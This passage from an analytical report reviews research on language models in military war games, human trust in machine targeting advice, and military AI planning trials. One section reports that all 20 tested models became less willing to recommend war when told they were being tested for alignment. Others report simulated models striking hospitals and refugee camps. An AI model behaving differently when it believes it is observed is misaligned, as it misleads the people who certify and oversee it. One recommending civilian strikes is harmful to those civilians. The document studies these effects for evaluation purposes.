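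Other designs give very different results, which is the more damaging problem for Payne's findings. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a game based on the Cuban Missile Crisis, with at most four moves. A language model proposed actions for each side, and the program picked the path on which each side's choices were best given the other's. In 60 runs, 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation. The subject may partly explain this, since the models were surely trained on accounts of how the real crisis ended.

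*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay's article for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes another approach. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, and made it weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Over hundreds of simulated wars set in the 2030s, countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the fighting in one region, and that use usually stayed limited. The wars most often ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay considers games like Payne's a poor guide to real escalation. However, a model given the conclusions of human exercises may repeat them, in which case its agreement with those exercises confirms very little.

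### Counting by decision instead of by game

Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of having them play a war game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and adding sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Threat and use were separate answers, so the results distinguish between them.

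The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation responses, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The eight models included GPT-5.2, which reached Payne's level for nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. If a player chooses nuclear use with probability *p* at each decision, the chance of at least one use in *n* decisions is:

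1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An average game of Payne's had 31 decisions, two for each turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a nuclear weapon would be used at least once in 47 per cent of games. Payne's own results also look less extreme when counted per decision. Excluding the last turn of each game, the models acted at 450 or above 28 times in roughly 600 decisions, or about one in 20. That is still far more often than any human leader since 1945, and a war is not restrained if either side uses a nuclear weapon even once.

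The benchmark also tested whether a model gives the same answer when given the same prompt five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

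The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of responses) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). The difference could reflect prejudice or a fair reading of the two countries' policies, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would settle the question. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

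### One sentence about testing

A model may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each prompt gave five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and marked each one high or low, which made 32 possible combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times, from 0 (definitely no war) to 100 (definitely war), and then ten more times with one sentence added at the start of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The models made 12,800 judgements in total.

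The sentence lowered the average willingness to start the war by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29. Willingness fell in all 20 models, by at least 5.41 points. In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 26.83 to almost zero.

It would be natural to conclude that the sentence made the models care more about civilians. Chupilkin could check this, because he varied each forecast separately and could see how much it moved the score. As the scores bunched together near zero once the sentence was there, he measured each effect against the spread of the model's own scores, in standard deviations:

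| Forecast changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

A high chance of victory and high public support made war more attractive, and the other three factors made it less so. The models became less inclined towards war, but the weight they gave to civilian victims barely changed, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mainly because the chance of victory and public support counted for less. The models also gave less relative weight to dead soldiers.

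This is a problem for anyone who certifies military software, because a model that looks peaceful in an announced safety test may be more willing to recommend war without the announcement. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was deceiving him, and he tried only one very direct sentence, so the effect of subtler hints is unknown. An army could put the sentence in every prompt to get more cautious advice, but that advice would depend less on whether the operation was likely to work, which a commander needs to know.

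### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports the experiment closest to targeting. It adapts Rivera's design to an air war among six countries over 14 turns. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. On each turn a country could take three of 30 actions, 15 of which were strikes. Five strikes hit military targets, and five hit sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or power station. The other five, which appear to break the rule of distinction outright, hit purely civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

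LLaMA struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. LLaMA's average was only about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions possible in a simulation, in which six countries could each take three actions on each of 14 turns. But a single strike on a hospital is still probably a war crime, regardless of how many other actions are lawful.

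Drinkall also used three real attacks to set a fixed number of expected civilian casualties for each type of civilian or mixed-use target: 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. All three models became more tolerant of harm as the war went on. This is a reason to test planning software over a long operation as well as on single questions.

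The numbers are rough. Drinkall concedes that a menu on which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and no officers played the same game for comparison. Every target was also labeled correctly, so a simple version of Arkin's ethical governor could have stopped all the strikes on civilian targets by deleting five lines from the menu. On a real battlefield the labels can be wrong, as they probably were for the school in Minab.

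### Ways to make models escalate less

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is premature, because users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They reran Rivera's game ten times for each change they tried, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. The instructions were then changed, with the temperature back at 1. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its goals against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28 per cent. Asking it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered the score by 57 per cent, and there were no nuclear strikes. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference (8 per cent).

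These are large effects for such small changes, but Elbaum and Panter tested one weak model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals. A commander would want to know that, because GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and lost every one. A user could presumably also make a model escalate more with a single instruction.

Language can have a similar effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board-game scenario in which they advised a nuclear power facing a non-nuclear opponent. In one version, the nuclear power was already winning comfortably, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40 per cent of runs in English but never in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning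 and 37 per cent with Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win, but did not mention civilians.

### What a military staff can learn from this

Nobody proposes to let these models launch missiles, but as Payne points out in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), human strategists already get advice from them, and it shapes their discussions. For a staff that uses a model to draft plans, the most useful finding is that this advice is unstable. It changes with the model, the deadline, the language, the temperature setting and a single sentence about testing, and it often changes even when all of these stay the same. A captain who asks once and passes on the answer has seen only one of the possible answers, which may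 include the opposite recommendation. Asking five times, with the options in a different order each time, takes little effort and would reveal this variation.

The staff can't predict from these experiments how its own system will behave. Jensen and colleagues note that a model with particular instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the bare versions they tested. An army would have to test the system it uses, on brigade-sized problems with real time limits, and give the same problems to officers. If the officers recommended more unlawful strikes than the model did, the result would support Arkin's argument.

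### Why the games cannot reveal empathy

Some of these experiments measure cognitive empathy, but only as the ability to predict what an opponent will do. In Payne's games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the scale that runs to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The forecasts failed at some important moments, such as when Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Human leaders make the same mistake, and researchers can score it in both people and models.

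How aggressive or restrained the models are in these games does not show whether they have affective empathy. A kind person may wipe out a rival's cities in a board game, because nobody actually dies. Mistral-7B's escalation fell by almost half when Elbaum and Panter changed a randomness setting, and it would be strange to say that this made the model more compassionate.

The models' written reasoning may not show why they held back. In the English runs where a strike was unnecessary, Touchent found that Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral words, such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. But the model generates its reasoning and its decision together, so the words may not have caused the restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning in Japanese, held back in most runs without mentioning victims or morality. It wrote that a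 launch was strategically unnecessary. Payne writes that models don't "feel" the horror of nuclear war. He may well be right, but a model that felt horror could produce the same transcript as one that had only learned to write about it.

The restraint argument doesn't depend on whether a machine feels pity, because a man it spares survives either way. Testing the argument requires counting how often models spare people they are allowed to kill. Touchent's scenario of a defenceless country comes closest, but destroying a whole country would be unlawful, so a model that declines is doing only what the law requires. Graves's bathing German was a lawful target, so a researcher could describe him in a prompt, give the model permission to fire but no particular need to, and count how often it spares him in a thousand runs.

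## How people respond when a machine advises them to use force

While a human stays in the loop, a program's bad advice kills someone only if a person acts on it. People can rely on a program's advice too much (automation bias) or reject it more than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion). Either mistake can be deadly. The Patriot crews believed false alarms, and the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct altitude data from their computer.

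Whether people rely on a machine too much or too little depends on how accurate it is, so experimenters have to know when its advice is correct. Because this is hard to know in a real war, researchers invent tasks with known answers. This lets them count mistakes, but it also makes the decisions less realistic.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs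 again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot partner agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or leave.

The robot's opinion was worthless because it could not process the photographs and disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decisions were up to the participant. In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 American adults worked online with one of three robots on a screen.

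| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or leave when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online adults' final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to what an officer would see.

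Following the robot made some sense given what the online adults believed. When two observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, it is reasonable to go with whichever is right more often. The adults rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who changed their answers had been only about 50 per cent confident in their original ones. They were wrong to think the robot was good at the task, but they had little chance to find this out because nobody told them which answers were correct.

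Hardly any of the students could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have. Two independent observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time agree in 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60 per cent, of rounds. A partner as good as the students would therefore have agreed with them in about seven rounds out of 12, and the useless robot agreed in six. Officers may find it similarly hard to judge a new targeting program, since they often don't learn whether it identified the last target correctly.

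Participants who first judged the targets to be civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who first judged them to be enemies, so the robot had more trouble persuading people to kill than to spare. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. It reduced the robot's influence but did not come close to eliminating it.

The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have deferred to a person as readily. The participants weren't soldiers, and the researchers stress that the memory task is nothing like real targeting.

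### West Point cadets and unknown aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft and a guide to three features (wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape). In most rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

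For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants could check the advice, unlike the people in the drone experiment. In the five easier rounds, the picture showed enough to work out the right answer, so Kahn and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake in those rounds. Automation bias meant switching to the AI's wrong answer, and algorithm aversion meant not switching to its right one. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. The rates of aversion were almost equal, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

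The percentages for automation bias look low partly because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. According to the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The figures for aversion are probably much too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice, and one who made the same mistake as the AI and kept that answer would count as having resisted incorrect advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge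 that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore uncertain. The comparison between cadets and the public is more useful than either group's total.

Cadets were harder to mislead partly because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the cadets were still harder to mislead after the researchers took practice scores into account. Cadets also knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was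 described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether that adviser was an AI or a person. The public made no significant distinction between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this, though they can't prove it. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and ChatGPT spread during the three years between the two surveys. Cadets are also not yet officers. The 236 cadets volunteered from an introductory course and spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey in return for a tiny grade bonus. They were not tired or frightened, and no superior was waiting for an answer. The study also didn't test errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine did not warn them.

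### Cadets who trusted their eyes

Australian cadets paid even less attention to a machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The stranger might be carrying something such as a rifle or a camera. Cadets controlled a gun with a mouse and were allowed to fire only if they saw clear hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

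The labels made no significant difference, whether they were right or wrong, even though the cadets had room to improve. In one set of clips, they were far more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera, which means they shot people who posed no threat. Correct labels could have prevented some of those shots, but there is no sign that they did.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and they think some cadets may have ignored the labels for that reason. They also suggest that people prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar machine. With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the contrast with the drone task makes sense, because people who were trying to remember a symbol they had glimpsed for less than a second relied on the robot, while people who could watch the stranger for themselves did not.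 An officer approving a target from a list is usually in a position closer to the first group's, because she sees the program's label and perhaps one image it selected.

### Israeli personnel and strikes that would kill civilians

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike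 would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias, which he says legal scholars too often take for granted. The result counts against the idea that soldiers generally defer to machines more than to people, but approval rates show only which source people prefer. Someone who approves nearly every strike an intelligence officer proposes, and slightly fewer of an AI's, may be relying too much on both. To find out, researchers would need to include targets they knew were wrong and count how many each group approved.

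The effect of detail could therefore be good or bad. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. They also made people more willing to approve the AI's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes were justified. A good explanation may make people less likely to reject a mistaken strike.

A reader who went through the paper's tables reported on Schneier on Security that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. When a person is involved in the decision, their anger can affect it, as the surveys of American troops in Iraq would suggest.

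### Advice about whose lives to sacrifice

In all of these tasks, the machine gave advice about a fact or a proposed strike. A program could also advise on how to weigh some lives against others, and one might expect people to listen least to that advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested this with 62 American military cadets, whose average age was 19. For three months the cadets practised command tasks with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

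Afterwards each cadet faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with about four million. The three in between were compromises. Cadets first chose without advice. Their assistant then recommended, in writing, keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. After they chose again, the assistant instead recommended keeping civilian deaths as low as possible, and they made a final choice.

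The first recommendation changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 per cent). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and every cadet who changed at that stage moved towards protecting civilians. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less protective.

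The figures for robots and humans were nearly identical, but with so few cadets the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The second recommendation may also have been so effective because it came last or because it suited most cadets' original leanings. The researchers always gave the two recommendations in the same order, so they can't tell whether either explanation is right. A hypothetical choice involving millions of deaths is also very different from a decision about one farmhouse.

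Cadets' written explanations differed more than their choices did. One wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness", and another, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A third remark was that its advice "lacks the human element of honor and empathy". Several thought it saw only the goal or the numbers, not the rest of the situation. Cadets with a human assistant could be just as dismissive, and one called his an idiot, but none doubted that the assistant could reason morally.

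Few cadets said they were simply obeying, whichever kind of assistant they had. They gave their own reasons, such as the lower death toll or a soldier's duty to take risks so that civilians don't have to. Some refused the first recommendation on those grounds, and one wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster". The cadets who did change their minds seem to have been swayed more by the robot's arguments than by its authority, and a cadet can accept an argument about numbers without trusting its source.

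Tossell and colleagues distinguish epistemic trust, which means relying on an adviser because it perceives, knows or reasons better than you do, from moral trust, which means being willing to endorse its values. The cadets who doubted the robot did not trust it morally, though one of them still thought it probably had decent information behind its suggestion.

### What officers say would earn their trust

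Surveys of more senior officers mostly concern epistemic trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior posts. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random. Comparing the answers lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters to the officers, even if the officers couldn't have said this themselves.

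Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success, which Lushenko takes as evidence against the claim that military people defer to machines uncritically. His questions concerned advice on strategy. He argues that the same attitudes probably apply to tactical decisions, but he did not test that.

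Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. By that definition, an officer can trust a program completely without believing it understands anything about right and wrong.

Officers' stated trust in machines may also be a poor predictor of what they will authorise. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members generally question the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Yet Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that distrust may not stop officers from approving these technologies. They may do so for reasons such as orders, time pressure and fear that the enemy already has them. Distrust in a survey is therefore weak evidence that officers would use their veto.

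### Whether accuracy overcomes public opposition

Most people oppose autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) cites a survey in which about 55 per cent of American adults opposed them and international polls in which about 61 per cent of respondents did. Campaigners for a ban use such figures to argue that these weapons offend the public conscience, which the Martens Clause protects. But a poll that asks about "killer robots" without context may partly measure dislike of killing.

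For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how automated they were. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country.

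People who thought AI was generally beneficial were much more supportive of military AI, and so, to a lesser extent, were people with hawkish views on foreign policy. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for attitudes to fully autonomous killing and had little to do with attitudes to military AI as a whole. Many people therefore seem to accept software that helps a commander choose targets, even though it can influence who dies almost as much as an autonomous weapon does. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them regard it as a dangerous necessity.

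Rosendorf and colleagues tested whether 999 Americans would still oppose autonomous drones if the drones made fewer mistakes. In their scenario, a commander fighting insurgents under a United Nations mandate could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Participants read different versions of the scenario, which varied each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the text named officers who would answer for civilian deaths.

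People tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone when the autonomous one was no more accurate. When the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target, preferences shifted quickly in its favour. Naming the officers responsible did not reduce opposition to the autonomous drone, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased it.

The result also holds outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment that the same team and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error. The type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

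Many people, then, oppose autonomous weapons largely because they believe machines make more mistakes. This is awkward for campaigners who rely on polls, because opinion could turn if the machines improve. It also suggests much of the public does not share Heyns's view that dignity overrides any gain in accuracy, though he could fairly reply that a survey can't settle a moral question.

However, the experiments tested the effect of accuracy under favorable conditions, because participants were given the error rates as facts. In a real war, they would have only the army's word. The weapon's mistakes may be secret, and it may be less accurate in a crowded town than on a test range. An army claiming that its weapon was more accurate might well face more disbelief than Rosendorf and colleagues did.

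### Distrusting a machine's morals and following its labels

People may trust a machine to identify what is in a picture but not to judge whether a family's death is acceptable. This distinction mostly reconciles findings that otherwise seem contradictory. People say that a computer has no morals, and Israeli personnel preferred strikes proposed by humans, yet most people in the drone experiment reversed a decision about killing because a robot disagreed. That decision depended on a question of fact, whether a photograph showed an enemy symbol.

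The facts often decide the moral question. In the orchard, the software labeled the vehicles as howitzers and reported that it had observed no civilians. If the colonel believed both statements, she had little moral reason to refuse. She might have refused outright if the software had reported that the lives of the people in the farmhouse were worth less than the howitzers. A commander's empathy protects those people only if she knows that they may be there, so distrusting the machine's values doesn't help unless she also questions its labels.

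People seem to follow those labels more when they are unsure and can't check them, as in the drone task, and less when they can see the evidence themselves. Warnings and training may make them more careful. The prospect of civilian deaths made Israeli personnel more wary of the machine, but it can do so only if the screen shows that civilians are at risk.

The experiments may also underestimate automation bias. In the drone and aircraft tasks, the machine was right only about half the time, and participants used it for a dozen rounds or fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a program be right for three weeks has good reason to trust it, so she is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

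Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Deliberating first may not be enough. Participants in their own experiments committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. They could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory of the image. A second image or a report from another source would probably help more, as the arithmetic of the veto also implies.

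A preference for human advice also does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find every target. In his example, a human process identifies 100 targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 in a day. At that rate the system would propose more than 18,000 in a year. Even if officers were so averse to the machine that they rejected nine in ten of its proposals, they would still approve over 1,800 strikes, 18 times the number of targets the human process identified.

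## Trials of AI planning and war-gaming tools by military staffs

Armed forces have begun to try AI on staff planning in schools, laboratories and exercises. Most experiments on machine advice give one person a question with a known answer, whereas several officers may spend hours on a military plan, with no answer key to check it against. The military trials usually measure how fast the tool is and how highly judges rate its plans. A brigade commander would also want to know whether the plans take account of civilians and whether the staff would notice a bad one.

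### How COA-GPT drafts and revises a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe the planning assistant that they built at the U.S. Army's research laboratory. It works like this:

1. The researchers write standing instructions for a language model. These tell it to act as a commander's assistant, summarise some doctrine (such as the six forms of manoeuvre, which include the flank attack) and list the commands it may give. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit.
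2. The commander supplies the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and coordinates. One version also accepts a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, a short account of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit.
4. Software draws the commands as arrows on a map.
5. The commander types a comment, and the model rewrites the plan. They can repeat this until she approves it.
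6. The program plays the approved plan many times in a simulator and reports the score and the losses.

The researchers never retrain the model. It gets the doctrine and the mission only from the text it is given, so a staff can change the battle scenario without waiting for a new program.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system with GPT-4 models in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge.

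Without comments, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored earlier AI programs on average, including one that had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of comments, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. However, its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and never changed it, whereas the expert steered the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the person or the model was better at planning.

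Much of the planning also came from the researchers, who used the same two comments every time. In one, they told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. In the other, they told it to leave one bridge to the scouts, split the ground force in two and advance on the enemy's artillery. The higher scores afterwards show that the model could carry out an idea that a person gave it, which is useful to a commander. The model was also given the position of every enemy unit, and most of them stayed put. A staff planning a real river crossing would have to guess at many of those positions.

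In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels could now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The program's manager, Amar Marathe, said that conveying a dispersed team's intent to a machine was a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory published this announcement during the exercise and included no performance results, so the 2024 scores remain the main published evidence of the plans' quality.

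In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted commercial software from Palantir to draft plans for a battalion, and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The software produced workable plans for some scenarios, but it sometimes misread data, gave inconsistent answers and was poor at graphics.

### Six AI tools against human planners

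The U.S. Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH, in which companies' AI tools and military crews solve the same problems. In the second trial, in 2025, the tools answered in under ten seconds, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the Air Force judged the software to be as accurate as people.

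The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out that a general who spoke to reporters afterwards was more careful. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that the tools were about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of their plans would not have worked and people would have to check them.

Checking the AI's solutions could take longer than the planning used to. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours per problem. In practice she would look only at the few that software ranked highest, so the software would eliminate most of the options before she saw them.

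The third trial, in autumn 2025, compared tools from six companies with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a Navy ship adrift without power. The people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and the best tool scored 97 per cent.

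Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, gave Breaking Defense several reasons not to read too much into this:

- The Air Force chose unfamiliar problems on purpose and put the participants under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents shortly before the trial. People forgot or mixed up the details, and the best software didn't.
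- The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written material so that its software could digest them.
- None of the six tools was ready for real use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach a plan that units can carry out.

The comparison is also between the best of six tools and the people's overall result, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 per cent. Even so, the gap is wide, and the conditions were plausible, since tired officers in wars do face unfamiliar problems and too much to read. The trial is good evidence that software can produce valid options quickly when somebody has prepared its data. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in a headquarters where the data arrives late, incomplete and in the wrong format.

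The Air Force has continued the work. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a related trial, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers another DASH experiment.

### Fourteen students against two

The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College ran its trial on mission analysis, the step the colonel's staff took first at the bridge. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, describes how 14 students did the analysis in the usual way while two others used AI agents.

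The pair gave each agent a job. One read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, shortfalls and risks. Another handled intelligence and saw only the documents an intelligence officer would need. A third combined their work into a mission statement and a timeline, and a fourth turned everything into briefing slides without seeing the original documents. This arrangement copies a human staff and shares one of its weaknesses, since an error in the intelligence agent's work would pass straight into the slides.

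The 14 students took about five hours. The pair took two hours, one of which they spent setting up the agents. The article reports a saving of three hours, but the saving in labour was much larger, from about 70 person-hours to four.

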